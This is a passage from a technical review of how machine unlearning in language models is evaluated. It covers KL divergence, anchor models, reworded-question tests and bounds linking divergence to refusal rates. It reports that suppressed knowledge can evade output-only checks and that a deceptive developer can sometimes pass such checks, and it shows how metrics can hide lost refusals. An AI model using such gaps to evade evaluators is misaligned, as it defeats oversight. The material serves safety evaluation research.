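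The fit was closer in a small image experiment, where it explained 96% of the variation. A network that had learned to recognise both digits and clothing was then trained to tell odd digits from even ones. It could name any even digit for an image of a 4 and still be right, so many different output distributions solved the task. Reverse KL explained 93% of the variation in how well the network still recognised clothing, while measures of weight change explained 34% to 58% and measures of activation change explained 52% to 55%.

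Equally correct models can be at very different distances from the original. Suppose the original gives correct answers a total probability of 0.7. The closest model that is always correct, by reverse KL, scales up the probabilities of those answers in proportion, for a divergence of $-\ln 0.7\approx 0.36$ nats. If training instead puts all the probability on one correct answer that the original gave a probability of 0.05, the divergence is $-\ln 0.05\approx 3.0$ nats. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the closest correct model.

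To test the explanation directly, they calculated the labels that would give perfect accuracy on the digit task with the smallest divergence, then used them for supervised fine-tuning. This model forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's advantage came from the distribution the model learned, not from the training algorithm.

This result doesn't apply directly to unlearning. The target of unlearning corresponds to the new task, so the equivalent claim would be that, among models that forget equally well, those that change less on the forget set suffer less damage elsewhere. Propose-then-project unlearning instead reduces the divergence on non-target contexts. Measuring drift on those contexts is more direct, but developers can measure it only on prompts they think to include. Shenfeld and colleagues valued the new-task measure partly because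 it didn't require a list of everything the model could already do. They acknowledge that they can't explain why the relationship holds and that it may not hold in the largest models.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting "does not always hold", even among small models. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic. Reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Removing its explicit KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. They attribute the protection mainly to training on the model's own current answers. Their tests of retained behaviour included two safety datasets, but the main results average these with other tasks.

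## Testing the measures on models whose contents are known

Any link between divergence and forgetting is only as reliable as the measure of forgetting, and nobody can inspect an unlearned model directly to see what it still contains. Researchers can instead test the measure on models whose contents they know. They teach one model a set of invented facts and train another in the same way without them. A good measure should give clearly different results for the two models. If it doesn't, its result for an unlearned model is weak evidence of what that model has forgotten.

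In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested 12 measures this way. They trained 30 models on facts about the TOFU authors to be forgotten, presented in formats such as biographies and question-answer pairs, and another 30 on similar data without those facts. For each measure they computed the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen model with the facts scores higher than a randomly chosen model without them. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Truth Ratio, which compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers, reached 0.95, compared with 0.82 for the plain probability of the right answer and 0.79 for ROUGE.

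They also fine-tuned unlearned models on the forget set and compared how fast each measure recovered with how fast it rose in a never-taught model. A measure scores 1 on this test if the unlearned models relearn no faster than the never-taught one. Truth Ratio scored only 0.43. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) repeated the tests with 20 measures and also found that Truth Ratio scored much higher on separating the two groups (0.947) than on relearning (0.234).

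Each of the 60 models had either learned the facts or never seen them. None had learned the facts and then been trained to hide them, which is the case that matters most for unlearning. A measure can therefore separate the two groups almost perfectly and still miss knowledge that a model retains but no longer expresses.

### Restoration and suppression

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, built a more tightly controlled test. They taught each language model eight made-up facts about things that don't exist, mixed with ordinary Wikipedia text. Four facts were to be forgotten and four retained. They trained the retrained reference on the same stream without the four facts to be forgotten. Because the models learned both sets together, a developer can't "unlearn" by going back to the earlier model, which was never trained on the retained facts either. Its loss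 on them would be 6.6 nats, compared with 2.4 for the reference.

Yang and Yeung ran the experiment on nine models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, from five families, with five random seeds each. This gave 45 model-seed combinations, which they call cells, and 820 unlearned candidates.

Restoration methods try to bring back the model's earlier behaviour on the forget facts. For example, KL reversion trains the model to match the base model's output distributions on those facts and keep its current distributions elsewhere. Task-vector negation measures how the weights change when a model learns only the forget facts, then subtracts that change. Suppression methods, here gradient ascent and NPO with a retain loss, only make the learned answers less probable.

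Among models that had forgotten equally well, the reverse KL divergence from the reference was about 2 to 4 nats for restoration models and about 5 to 7 for suppression models, measured on questions about both forgotten and retained facts. The suppression models were further from the reference on both kinds of fact. They gave the forgotten answers much lower probability than the reference did, and they over-learned the retained facts, with a loss near zero and far below the reference's. On TOFU, which has a published retrained model, the divergence was about 0.1 nats for restoration and 0.7 to 1.2 for suppression.

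### Trained and held-out phrasings

These divergences were measured on the phrasings used in training. When Yang and Yeung reworded the questions, they found that many of the models closest to the reference still retained the facts. Candidates that looked adequate on the trained phrasings had a loss on the reworded forget questions 2.82 nats below the level for facts a model never learned (95% interval 2.48 to 3.16), which corresponds to a probability about 17 times as high.

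To catch such models, Yang and Yeung compared each candidate with the base model, which had never learned any of the facts. For every fact $i$ they computed

$$\Delta_i=L_{\text{candidate}}(i)-L_{\text{base}}(i)$$

where $L$ is the loss on reworded questions. They did this for the four forget facts and for 16 other invented facts that no model had ever seen. If $\Delta$ is significantly lower for the forget facts, the candidate still knows something about them. The comparison with unseen facts guards against mistaking general damage for forgetting. Suppose unlearning raises the loss by 3 nats on the forget facts and by 6 on the unseen ones. The first number alone looks like successful forgetting, but the candidate still finds the forgotten answers easier than it should.

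This screen excluded 498 of the 820 candidates. On models with known contents, it rejected the model that had learned everything in all 45 cells and accepted the retrained reference in 44. The screen can exclude a candidate only if there are enough unseen facts. With four forget facts and four unseen ones, there are 70 ways to choose which ranks the forget facts take, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/70. Correcting for 20 candidates per cell required a threshold of 1/400, so the test could not have excluded any candidate, however much it had retained. With 16 unseen facts, the minimum is 1/4,845, which is below the threshold.

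A model can pass the screen without having returned to the never-taught state. Of the 322 models that passed, only 28% had losses on the forget facts that matched those on unseen facts to within the variation between retrained models. Yang and Yeung also showed that someone trying to deceive an evaluator can sometimes get a model that retains its knowledge past every check that uses only outputs.

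The screen also fails when a model can infer the forgotten answers from other knowledge. On TOFU, the retrained model's loss on the forgotten questions is about 0.5 to 2 nats, because it can infer much of an answer from the style of the other answers. The loss on new invented questions is about 8 nats. The screen used the new questions as its baseline, so it rejected every candidate because each appeared to retain too much. A developer in this situation still needs the retrained model.

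*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording questions matters for real facts too. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to forget 25 facts about the Challenger disaster. A direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart, while a reverse question gives the 73 seconds and asks which shuttle it was. An indirect question refers to "the disaster of January 1986" instead of naming Challenger. The table shows the percentage of facts that the model still gave in response to at least one version of a question. The last column is for models trained on a broader dataset with both direct and reverse questions.

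| Method | Direct questions | All questions | All questions, broader training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| JensUn | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| NPO | 16 | 96 | 12 |
| PDU | 12 | 92 | 36 |
| RMU | 4 | 100 | 100 |

NPO had apparently removed most of the facts, but the model recalled nearly all of them when the question was reversed. Broader training data fixed most of this problem for NPO but didn't help with RMU. A lucky guess would count as remembering here, but guessing can't explain a jump from 4% to 100%.

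### How much retrained models differ from each other

Interpreting a model's distance from a retrained reference requires knowing how much retrained models differ from each other. Yang and Yeung retrained the reference three times in one cell from each family and compared the loss on each held-out fact. The 90th percentile of the difference between two retrained models was 0.93 nats in the median family and ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 across families. A candidate that differs from the reference by less than this noise floor may be no worse than another retrained model. The noise floor is uncertain because three retrainings per family are few for estimating a 90th percentile.

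In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) used ten retrained image classifiers as a reference population. They compared the models' internal activations with a similarity score that is 1 for identical patterns. When the task was to forget one class of images, the retrained models had an average similarity of 0.80 to each other on that class. The model unlearned with SCRUB got every forgotten image wrong and 99% of the others right, but its similarity to the retrained models was only 0.52, lower than the original model's 0.58. Without the figure for retrained models, a reader couldn't tell whether 0.52 was unusual. The paper treats a result outside the retrained models' range as evidence of a mismatch, but it doesn't treat a result inside that range as proof of forgetting.

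The model that goes into unlearning varies between training runs as well. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, split the variance of an average result into two parts. With $I$ separately trained models and $J$ unlearning runs on each, it is

$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

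Many studies train one model and unlearn it several times, which reduces only the variance from unlearning. For UNSIR, an image-unlearning method, the variance of accuracy on the forgotten class averaged 38.6 between trained models and 22.9 between unlearning runs on the same model. With ten unlearning runs on a single trained model, the mean accuracy would have a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. Using ten trained models with one run each would reduce it to 2.5.

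In the same image experiments, the accuracy of retrained models varied less than that of most unlearned ones. The noise Yang and Yeung found was much more noticeable, perhaps because a log-probability can change a lot without changing which answer is most probable. Anyone who reports a divergence from a retrained model therefore needs to know how noisy that divergence is, since stable accuracy doesn't guarantee a stable divergence.

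### Why the reference failed the fixed thresholds

Yang and Yeung originally planned to certify a candidate if it passed the held-out screen and met two fixed thresholds. The first was a loss of at most 0.5 nats on retained facts. The second was for a round trip, in which they taught the candidate the forgotten facts again. This should recreate the model from before unlearning if unlearning had done no other damage, so the retaught model's divergence from that earlier model had to be at most 0.5 nats on retained facts and ordinary text.

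Only 3 of the 820 candidates met all the requirements. Before attributing the failures to the unlearning methods, Yang and Yeung ran the same tests on the retrained reference, which passed in only 1 of the 45 cells.

The thresholds were too strict for this experiment. A loss of 0.5 nats corresponds to a probability of 0.61, but even before unlearning, the models' median loss on the retained facts was 1.20 nats, or a probability of 0.30, and they met the threshold in only 4 cells. The round trip had a similar flaw, because further training changes any model a little. When Yang and Yeung retaught the facts to models that already knew them, the median divergence was 0.92 nats, and it grew with the number of training steps.

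They then replaced the fixed thresholds with limits based on what the reference and the original model achieved, allowing for retraining noise. Under these limits, 38 candidates in 15 cells passed, 29 of them from the Qwen family. Qwen's retrained models differed most, so its limits were the loosest. When they applied the tightest family's tolerance to all the models, only four candidates passed.

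For those 15 cells, the table compares the candidates that different selection rules would choose. Both columns give average distances, in nats, from the retrained reference.

| Rule for choosing a candidate | Gap on held-out forget facts | KL divergence on trained phrasings |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated limits | 0.80 | 3.56 |
| Fixed thresholds | 3.30 | 2.10 |
| Smallest divergence on trained phrasings | 5.17 | 1.55 |

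The choices rank in opposite order in the two columns. The recalibrated rule selects for a small gap on held-out facts, so its 0.80 is partly built in, as Yang and Yeung acknowledge. The 5.17 can't be explained this way. Choosing the model with the smallest divergence picked models that were far from the reference when the wording changed.

This also weakens the earlier case for restoration. None of the KL-reversion candidates passed the recalibrated limits, while 4% of those from gradient ascent, NPO and task-vector negation did. The highest pass rate was 16%, for a method that switches off selected weights. KL reversion had looked much better than it was because the divergence was small on familiar phrasings.

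### Present, absent and suppressed anchors

In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) added the hidden-knowledge case that earlier tests lacked. He invented 156 people, each born in one of 12 cities, and taught GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base the birthplaces of 108 of them. The task was then to make the models forget 48 of those birthplaces and retain the other 60. The remaining 48 people were controls whom no model had learned about.

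Kaleem compared unlearned models with three kinds of anchors, which are models whose contents he knew. The present anchor had learned the facts and never unlearned them, and the absent anchor was retrained without data on the 48 people. To make the suppressed anchors, he used NPO to train only the last layer or roughly the last quarter of the network, and froze the layers below. The frozen layers still compute exactly what they computed before unlearning, so the facts remain there even if the model can no longer output them.

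To keep general damage from distorting the comparison, he used the earliest checkpoint at which a model got at most 15% of the forgotten cities right, kept at least 80% of its accuracy on retained people, and had not become much worse at predicting ordinary text. He then computed an AUROC for each measure over the 48 forgotten people, using the absent anchor as the baseline.

Answers alone could not separate hidden facts from missing ones. The AUROC was 0.52 to 0.55 on familiar questions and 0.51 to 0.58 on reworded ones. Three internal measures did better:

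- A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict the city from a layer's activations. It scored 0.81 to 0.91.
- The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer, to see which answer that layer already favours. It scored 0.88 to 1.00.
- Relearning gain is the improvement on half of the forgotten people after fine-tuning on the other half, compared with fine-tuning on people the model never knew. It scored 0.65 to 0.80.

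Retrained models with different seeds stayed close to 0.5 on the probes and the logit lens, so random variation doesn't explain those separations. Kaleem compared relearning with only one retrained model, so the random variation in that measure is unknown.

### When the internal measures disagree

The internal measures passed the tests on the anchors but gave conflicting results for ordinary unlearning. The table shows AUROCs for Qwen3, except that the relearning range for the suppressed anchors also includes GPT-2.

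| Measure | Suppressed anchors | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.88–0.99 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning gain | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

The probe and relearning results clearly conflict for RMU. A probe finds no more trace of the facts than in a model that never learned them, yet the RMU model relearns them much faster. Kaleem reports the same conflict for NPO, but the evidence is weaker. The AUROCs for the probe and for relearning are almost the same, and with 48 people per model their standard error is roughly 0.06, so neither is far from chance in any single run. Kaleem relies mainly on a second scale, on which the absent anchor is 0 and the present anchor is 1. NPO scores at most 0.11 on this scale by probes and 0.70 to 0.84 by relearning, but he warns that the scale is unstable for relearning.

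Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, give stronger evidence that relearning can reveal knowledge that output comparisons miss. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output distributions in both languages until the KL divergence was close to zero. Any comparison of outputs on such text would have indicated nearly perfect unlearning of Korean. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster.

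As a control, Lee and colleagues trained a model with random starting weights to copy the same outputs. It relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so the bilingual model's faster relearning must have come from its old weights. An experiment with multiplication and division gave the same result. Yong and colleagues proved that a classifier can match a retrained one's outputs exactly and still differ from it internally. Zero divergence from a retrained reference shows that a model behaves like the reference on the tested inputs, but not how much training it would take to bring the old behaviour back.

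### Over-suppression

Output probabilities revealed over-suppression, which Kaleem's accuracy scores missed. There is no particular reason for a model that never learned where someone was born to give the true city an unusually low probability, but the unlearned models did. The AUROC for the log-probability of the correct city was 0.10 to 0.17 for every unlearned model, so the city's probability was usually lower than under the absent anchor.

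On GPT-2, the absent anchor gave the correct city an average log-probability of −9.0 nats. Equal probabilities for the 12 cities would give −2.5, so this model presumably assigned high probability to wrong answers. The two NPO models averaged −33 and −36, and the suppressed anchors −28 and −46. On Qwen3, NPO ended 23 to 46 nats below the absent anchor and RMU 8 nats below.

The correct cities of the control people also became less probable, so some of the drop was general damage. General damage accounted for about two thirds of NPO's drop on GPT-2 and 30% to 43% on Qwen3. The rest was specific to the people the model had to forget.

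A loss with no stopping point tends to produce this overshoot. Dorna and colleagues saw it on TOFU, where gradient difference scored 0.97 on their scale of forgetting and the retrained model scored 0.31. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, scored 0.32. Such changes can reveal to outsiders that a model has undergone unlearning. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025), classifiers trained only on responses to general-knowledge questions still recognised NPO-unlearned models from their responses to hazardous-knowledge questions with over 99% accuracy.

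Yang and Yeung's result points in the opposite direction from Kaleem's, although Kaleem writes that they found the same gap, "about 2.8 nats below the never-learned level". Yang and Yeung report a *loss* 2.82 nats lower, which means the correct answer was too probable and the model had retained it. Kaleem reports a lower *log-probability*, which means the correct answer was too improbable. Their finding that gradient ascent and NPO pushed the forgotten answers far past the reference does agree with his.

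One model can make both errors. Suppose a model that was never taught the correct answer gives it a probability of 0.01 however the question is worded, and an unlearned model behaves as follows.

| Phrasing | Never-taught | Unlearned | Difference in loss (nats) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in unlearning | 0.01 | 0.0001 | +4.61 | Over-suppression |
| New | 0.01 | 0.168 | −2.82 | Residual knowledge |

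An average over the two phrasings would give +0.89 and suggest mild over-suppression, although the model often gives the answer to a reworded question.

KL divergence doesn't show whether an unlearned model gives the right answer too much probability or too little. Suppose a retrained model gives the right answer a probability of 0.10. An unlearned model that gives it 0.50 and one that gives it 0.001 both have a forward divergence of 0.37 nats (counting all wrong answers as one), even though the first still answers correctly half the time and the second almost never does. An evaluator needs to report the signed change in the answer's log-probability alongside the divergence, separately for trained and new phrasings.

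Kaleem recommends the log-probability check because it takes little compute and flagged every unlearned model in his tests. Failing the check is good evidence that a model differs from a retrained one, but passing is much weaker evidence that the two match. An unlearning method could stop at exactly the right probability and leave the knowledge in the weights, as Lee and colleagues' bilingual model shows.

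### The drift-ratio rule

An unpublished earlier version of Kaleem's study counted unlearning as specific if it moved the activations for forgotten people at least 1.5 times as far as those for control people. Kaleem calls this movement drift, but it is a change in activations, not output distributions. When he tested the rule on models with known contents, it produced both false positives and false negatives.

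The ratio test rejected a real removal. LEACE is a mathematical procedure that removes all the information a linear probe could use, and the probe's accuracy was zero at every layer after LEACE was applied. Yet on GPT-2 the ratio was only 1.08 to 1.40, always below the threshold, and on Qwen3 LEACE passed the test only in the upper layers.

The rule also accepted a model that still held the facts. One of the suppressed anchors on Qwen3 had a ratio of 1.60 in its last layer, although its other 27 layers had not changed. RMU passed easily, at 2.9 to 3.4, although it relearned quickly. NPO failed, at 1.04 to 1.24, even though probes recovered about as little from it as from RMU.

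The distance an edit moves activations doesn't measure how much information it removes. Suppose one number in each activation vector encodes the person's city. Setting that number to zero for everybody might move forgotten and control people equally far, giving a ratio of 1 even though the information is gone. Shifting an unrelated number by 3 for forgotten people and by 1 for controls gives a ratio of 3 but removes no information about the city. A ratio of output divergences would have the same weakness.

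### From invented facts to refusals

Most of these tests used small models and artificial tasks. Kaleem's larger model has 0.6 billion parameters, and every answer is a single token. On GPT-2, only two NPO runs met the conditions for comparison, and no RMU or gradient difference runs did. On Qwen3, NPO qualified mostly because he relaxed one of the limits after the first run. Yang and Yeung covered far more models but tested unlearning of only four facts in each. The exact noise levels and AUROCs are unlikely to be the same for a large commercial model. The failures on new phrasings are easier to generalise, because Peleg and colleagues found them with real events in a model that had learned about those events during ordinary pretraining.

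None of the tests measured refusals or other safety behaviour. Retraining noise would not be a problem in such tests, because they would compare the model with the aligned reference model. Testing new phrasings would matter just as much, since a model might still refuse the requests used to check it but comply with reworded ones.

In a comparable test for refusals, researchers would make two altered copies of an aligned model. One would comply with dangerous requests on a chosen subject, and the other would keep refusing them in different words. If researchers tuned both copies to the same average divergence from the original, they could see whether a proposed measure distinguishes the dangerous change from the harmless one.

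## Whether a small divergence shows that safety behaviour is retained

A developer who finds little drift on dangerous prompts would like to conclude that the model still refuses them. Mathematics supports part of that conclusion. Pinsker's inequality limits how much the probability of any event can differ between two distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$|P(A)-Q(A)|\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

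Here $A$ is any set of outcomes, such as all replies that refuse a request. If the divergence is 0.02 nats, the right-hand side is 0.10, so the refusal rate can have changed by at most 10 percentage points.

| Divergence (nats) | Largest possible change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 5 |
| 0.02 | 10 |
| 0.08 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 |

The bound scales with the square root of the divergence, so a guarantee ten times as strict requires a divergence a hundred times smaller. At 2 nats or more, the inequality rules nothing out.

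A developer who knows the aligned model's refusal rate can get a tighter bound than Pinsker's inequality gives by sorting replies into refusals and everything else, then finding the lowest refusal rate that fits the measured divergence. If the aligned model refused 98% of the time and the forward KL is 0.02 nats, the unlearned model must still refuse at least about 94% of the time, compared with 88% under Pinsker's inequality.

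The guarantee covers only the prompts on which the developer measured the divergence. The safety training that Sun and colleagues tested barely changed outputs on general prompts, so if something later undid it, a developer who measured divergence only on those prompts would probably find almost none. The developer can average the divergence over prompts, because the average change in refusals cannot exceed the limit set by the average divergence, but the prompts have to be the dangerous ones.

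For refusals, the divergence must also be the total over the whole reply. A mean of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 0.3 nats over a 300-token reply, which allows the refusal rate to change by as much as 39 percentage points. At 0.02 nats per token, the total is 6 nats and there is no guarantee. Finally, the model must sample its replies from the distributions that the developer compared.

### Changes that KL ranks in the wrong order

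Within these limits, a smaller divergence doesn't mean a smaller loss of refusals. Suppose "I" and "Sorry" always lead to a refusal, and "Sure" and "Here" always lead to compliance. The table compares two unlearned models with the same reference.

| First token | Reference | Reworded refusals | Lost refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| "Sorry" | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| "Sure" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.275 |
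| "Here" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.275 |
| Probability of refusing | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Forward KL from reference | 0 | 1.46 | 0.45 |

The model that refuses half as often as before has less than a third of the divergence of the model that only apologises more. This is consistent with Pinsker's inequality, since a divergence of 0.45 nats allows the refusal rate to fall by up to 48 points and it fell by 45. But a developer who chose the model with the smaller divergence would mistakenly release the one that refuses half as often.

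The second model refuses half as often, with the lowest divergence possible for that change, because it does not also reword its responses. An intervention that only removes refusals will therefore have a lower divergence than one that removes the same number and also changes the wording of responses.

A small average divergence can also hide a severe loss on a few prompts. With an average of 0.02 nats over 1,000 prompts, the probability of refusing could fall from 0.9 to 0.1 on 11 of them, which requires a divergence of at least 1.76 nats on each. The overall refusal rate would fall by less than one percentage point. If those 11 were the only prompts about nerve agents, for example, the model would have lost its safeguard on that subject.

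### When the model always takes the most probable token

The guarantee does not hold under greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token. Suppose the reference model gives "I", which begins a refusal, a probability of 0.51 and "Sure", which begins a compliant answer, 0.49, and the unlearned model reverses them. The divergence is 0.0008 nats. A model that samples at random would refuse 2 percentage points less often, about the most that Pinsker's inequality allows, but a greedy model would go from always refusing this prompt to always complying.

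What matters here is how close the aligned model was to a tie. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, gives an exact condition based on total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_v|p(v)-q(v)|$$

The most probable token can change only if the total variation is at least half the gap between the reference's two highest probabilities. In the example the gap is 0.02, so a total variation of 0.01 could be enough. If the reference's top two probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, the total variation would have to be at least 0.4, which by Pinsker's inequality requires a KL divergence of at least 0.32 nats.

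For a set of positions, the share whose top token changes is at most

$$F(h)+\frac{2\,\mathrm{TV}}{h}$$

where TV is now the average and $F(h)$ is the share of positions with a gap below $h$. Suppose 5% of dangerous prompts have a gap below 0.2 at the first token and the average total variation is 0.01. Then the top token can have changed on at most 15% of the prompts. An evaluator can find the prompts with small gaps from the aligned model alone, before anybody has unlearned anything, and test those directly.

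Felicio also measured how often top tokens change in practice, using 802 altered copies of 19 language models. Most were made with compression methods such as quantization, which stores weights at lower precision, and pruning, which removes some weights. The share of top tokens that changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. It was also roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, but the multiplier ranged from 0.13 to 0.565 depending on the model and the text. A divergence of 0.01 nats could therefore correspond to a change in anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of top tokens.

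Most of that range comes from averaging. Suppose every token in one text has a divergence of 0.01 nats, while in another text one token in a hundred has a divergence of 1 nat and the rest have none. Both texts average 0.01 nats, but the average of the square roots, which tracks changed tokens more closely, is 0.1 in the first and 0.01 in the second. When Felicio compared pairs of altered models across different models and texts, KL was smaller for the one with more changed tokens in 10.8% of pairs, compared with 1.3% for total variation. With the same model and text, the KL figure was only 0.2%.

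Reporting total variation alongside KL is sensible for unlearning too, especially when comparing concepts whose prompts differ a lot, but it doesn't solve the problem of direction. In the four-token example, total variation is 0.70 for the reworded refusals and 0.45 for the lost ones, so it ranks them in the same wrong order as KL. The multipliers also can't simply be carried over to unlearning. Compression moved the gap between the top two tokens up about as often as down, much as random noise would, whereas refusal unlearning is designed to push refusals towards the point where they flip. Felicio did not test fine-tuning and warns against assuming that the results apply to it.

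### Why early losses are hard to see

When a model changes steadily, KL divergence at first grows with the square of the change, so the refusal rate can fall in proportion to the number of training steps while the KL curve still looks flat. In the table below, the aligned model refuses 90% of the time, and training lowers that rate by one percentage point every ten steps without otherwise changing its replies. The last column applies Pinsker's inequality to the measured divergence.

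| Step | Refusal rate (%) | Forward KL (nats) | Largest loss the KL allows (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 89 | 0.0005 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 88 | 0.0020 | 3.2 |
| 40 | 86 | 0.0073 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.037 | 13.5 |
| 200 | 70 | 0.116 | 24.1 |
| 400 | 50 | 0.368 | 42.9 |

On a graph that ends at step 400, the divergence at step 40 would be only 2% of its final height, although a tenth of the eventual loss has already happened. A developer who waits for the curve to turn upwards will stop too late. Plotting the last column instead makes the early change visible and takes no extra work.

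Numerical error can distort measurements of such small divergences. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) compares the standard KL function in PyTorch, the library most researchers use to train neural networks, with high-precision calculations for quantized versions of a Qwen model. The function was least reliable for the versions closest to the original, which a developer would most want to approve. Guaranteeing that no behaviour's probability changes by more than one percentage point requires a divergence below 0.0002 nats, so the evaluator should first check that the function returns zero when comparing the aligned model with an identical copy.

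Rounding also affects greedy decoding. The 16-bit format that Felicio used for most runs rounds scores coarsely, and the top two tokens had exactly the same score at between 0.15% and 6.21% of positions. The response to a prompt at such a tie can flip for reasons unrelated to unlearning.

### Errors in the refusal score

A proxy can seem to predict poorly because the measure it is tested against is unreliable. Two common ways to score refusals are to search each reply for stock phrases and to ask a judge model whether the reply is harmful.

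Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) used both while testing AlignBeam, a method that restores refusals by blending in the predictions of a small safety-trained model. Their phrase list has 22 entries, including "sorry", "illegal" and "harmful". The table shows percentages for Llama-3.1-8B, a base model without safety training, on two sets of harmful requests.

| Test set and version | Refusals by phrase | Harmless replies by judge |
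|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, original | 15.0 | 49.1 |
| HarmBench, with AlignBeam | 79.6 | 91.6 |
| JailbreakBench, original | 30.0 | 11.0 |
| JailbreakBench, with AlignBeam | 80.0 | 79.0 |

On HarmBench, the original model's safety score is three times as high with the judge as with phrase matching. On JailbreakBench, phrase matching gives the higher safety score. The size of the improvement also depends on the scoring method. On HarmBench it is 65 points by phrase matching and 43 by the judge, while on JailbreakBench it is 50 and 68. Different judge models scored the two sets, which may explain part of the reversal.

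Chawla and colleagues give several reasons for the disagreement. Base models often produce repetitive or incoherent text, which is harmless but contains no refusal phrase. Safety-trained models may decline politely in words not on the list. Conversely, a model may apologise and then give the harmful answer, or comply while mentioning that the act is illegal.

They say the phrase count is conservative, meaning it understates safety. The JailbreakBench result for the original model contradicts this, and so does one of their supporting examples. On the WildJailbreak test, AlignBeam lowered a finance model's phrase score from 42.7% to 33.2%. Their table shows that the judge's score also fell slightly, from 43.2% to 41.4%, although they write that it rose.

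Phrase matching works as well as it does because refusals are uniform. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, collected two chat models' replies to 1,000 harmful and 1,000 ordinary instructions. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to the harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening for ordinary instructions appeared in about 1% of replies. They then trained a model to answer harmful prompts with either a fixed refusal or a fixed, unrelated sentence. It learned both within about 100 steps and repeated them almost perfectly on new harmful prompts.

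Phrase matching can easily count refusals when a model words them almost identically. If unlearning changes the stock phrase, the phrase-matching score can fall sharply across hundreds of prompts, and first-token divergence can rise sharply on the same prompts, even though the model still declines every request. Both measures would then wrongly indicate a loss of safety behaviour. A study that used phrase matching could find a very strong correlation between divergence and "lost refusals" for this reason alone.

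Phrase matching can also miss a safe answer both before and after unlearning. In the run by Mushtaq and colleagues that turned Qwen's warnings into code, neither the original warning about stepping in front of a truck nor the program that replaced it contains any of the 22 phrases, though a judge of harmfulness would accept both.

Even an accurate refusal rate is an incomplete measure of safety. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, average refusals over seven test sets but warn that this average does not distinguish appropriate refusals from indiscriminate ones, so they separately report refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts. On the average alone, a model that had begun to refuse everything would seem to have become safer.

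### Why multiple-choice tests are a weak check

General ability needs to be measured just as carefully, because a broken model can appear harmless. Multiple-choice accuracy barely changed when Mushtaq and colleagues' models lost refusals, and it can also change little when a model's ability to write is damaged. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to remove biosecurity knowledge, then tested the results with both multiple-choice and open questions.

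In one example, the models unlearned with NPO and RMU both switched from the correct answer, B, to D. When asked the same question without having to pick a letter, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string and the RMU model wrote an ungrammatical fragment. The share of open answers that still implied the correct answer was 0.70 for the original model, 0.02 for NPO, 0.16 for RMU and 0.38 for ELM, a method that steers the model towards answering like a novice. A score near zero can mean that the model has lost the knowledge or that it can no longer write a sentence.

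Tests of retained ability had the same weakness. Fan and colleagues report that NPO and similar methods did about as well as RMU on multiple-choice questions but much worse at following instructions and solving mathematics problems in free text. Their NPO model actually scored well below their RMU model on MMLU, at 46% compared with 60%, but the difference in open answers was larger.

The models' scores for individual tokens explain how this happens. NPO had lowered the scores of all four answer letters to similarly low values and raised the scores of meaningless tokens above them. A multiple-choice test compares only the four letters, so it does not detect that the model would never output any of them.

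KL divergence over the full vocabulary can detect changes that multiple-choice accuracy misses. If the total probability of the four answer letters falls from 0.99 to 0.01 but their proportions stay the same, accuracy does not change, while the forward KL is 4.5 nats. A large divergence is therefore a useful warning sign of general breakdown, whatever its value as evidence about refusals.

### Evidence from compressed models

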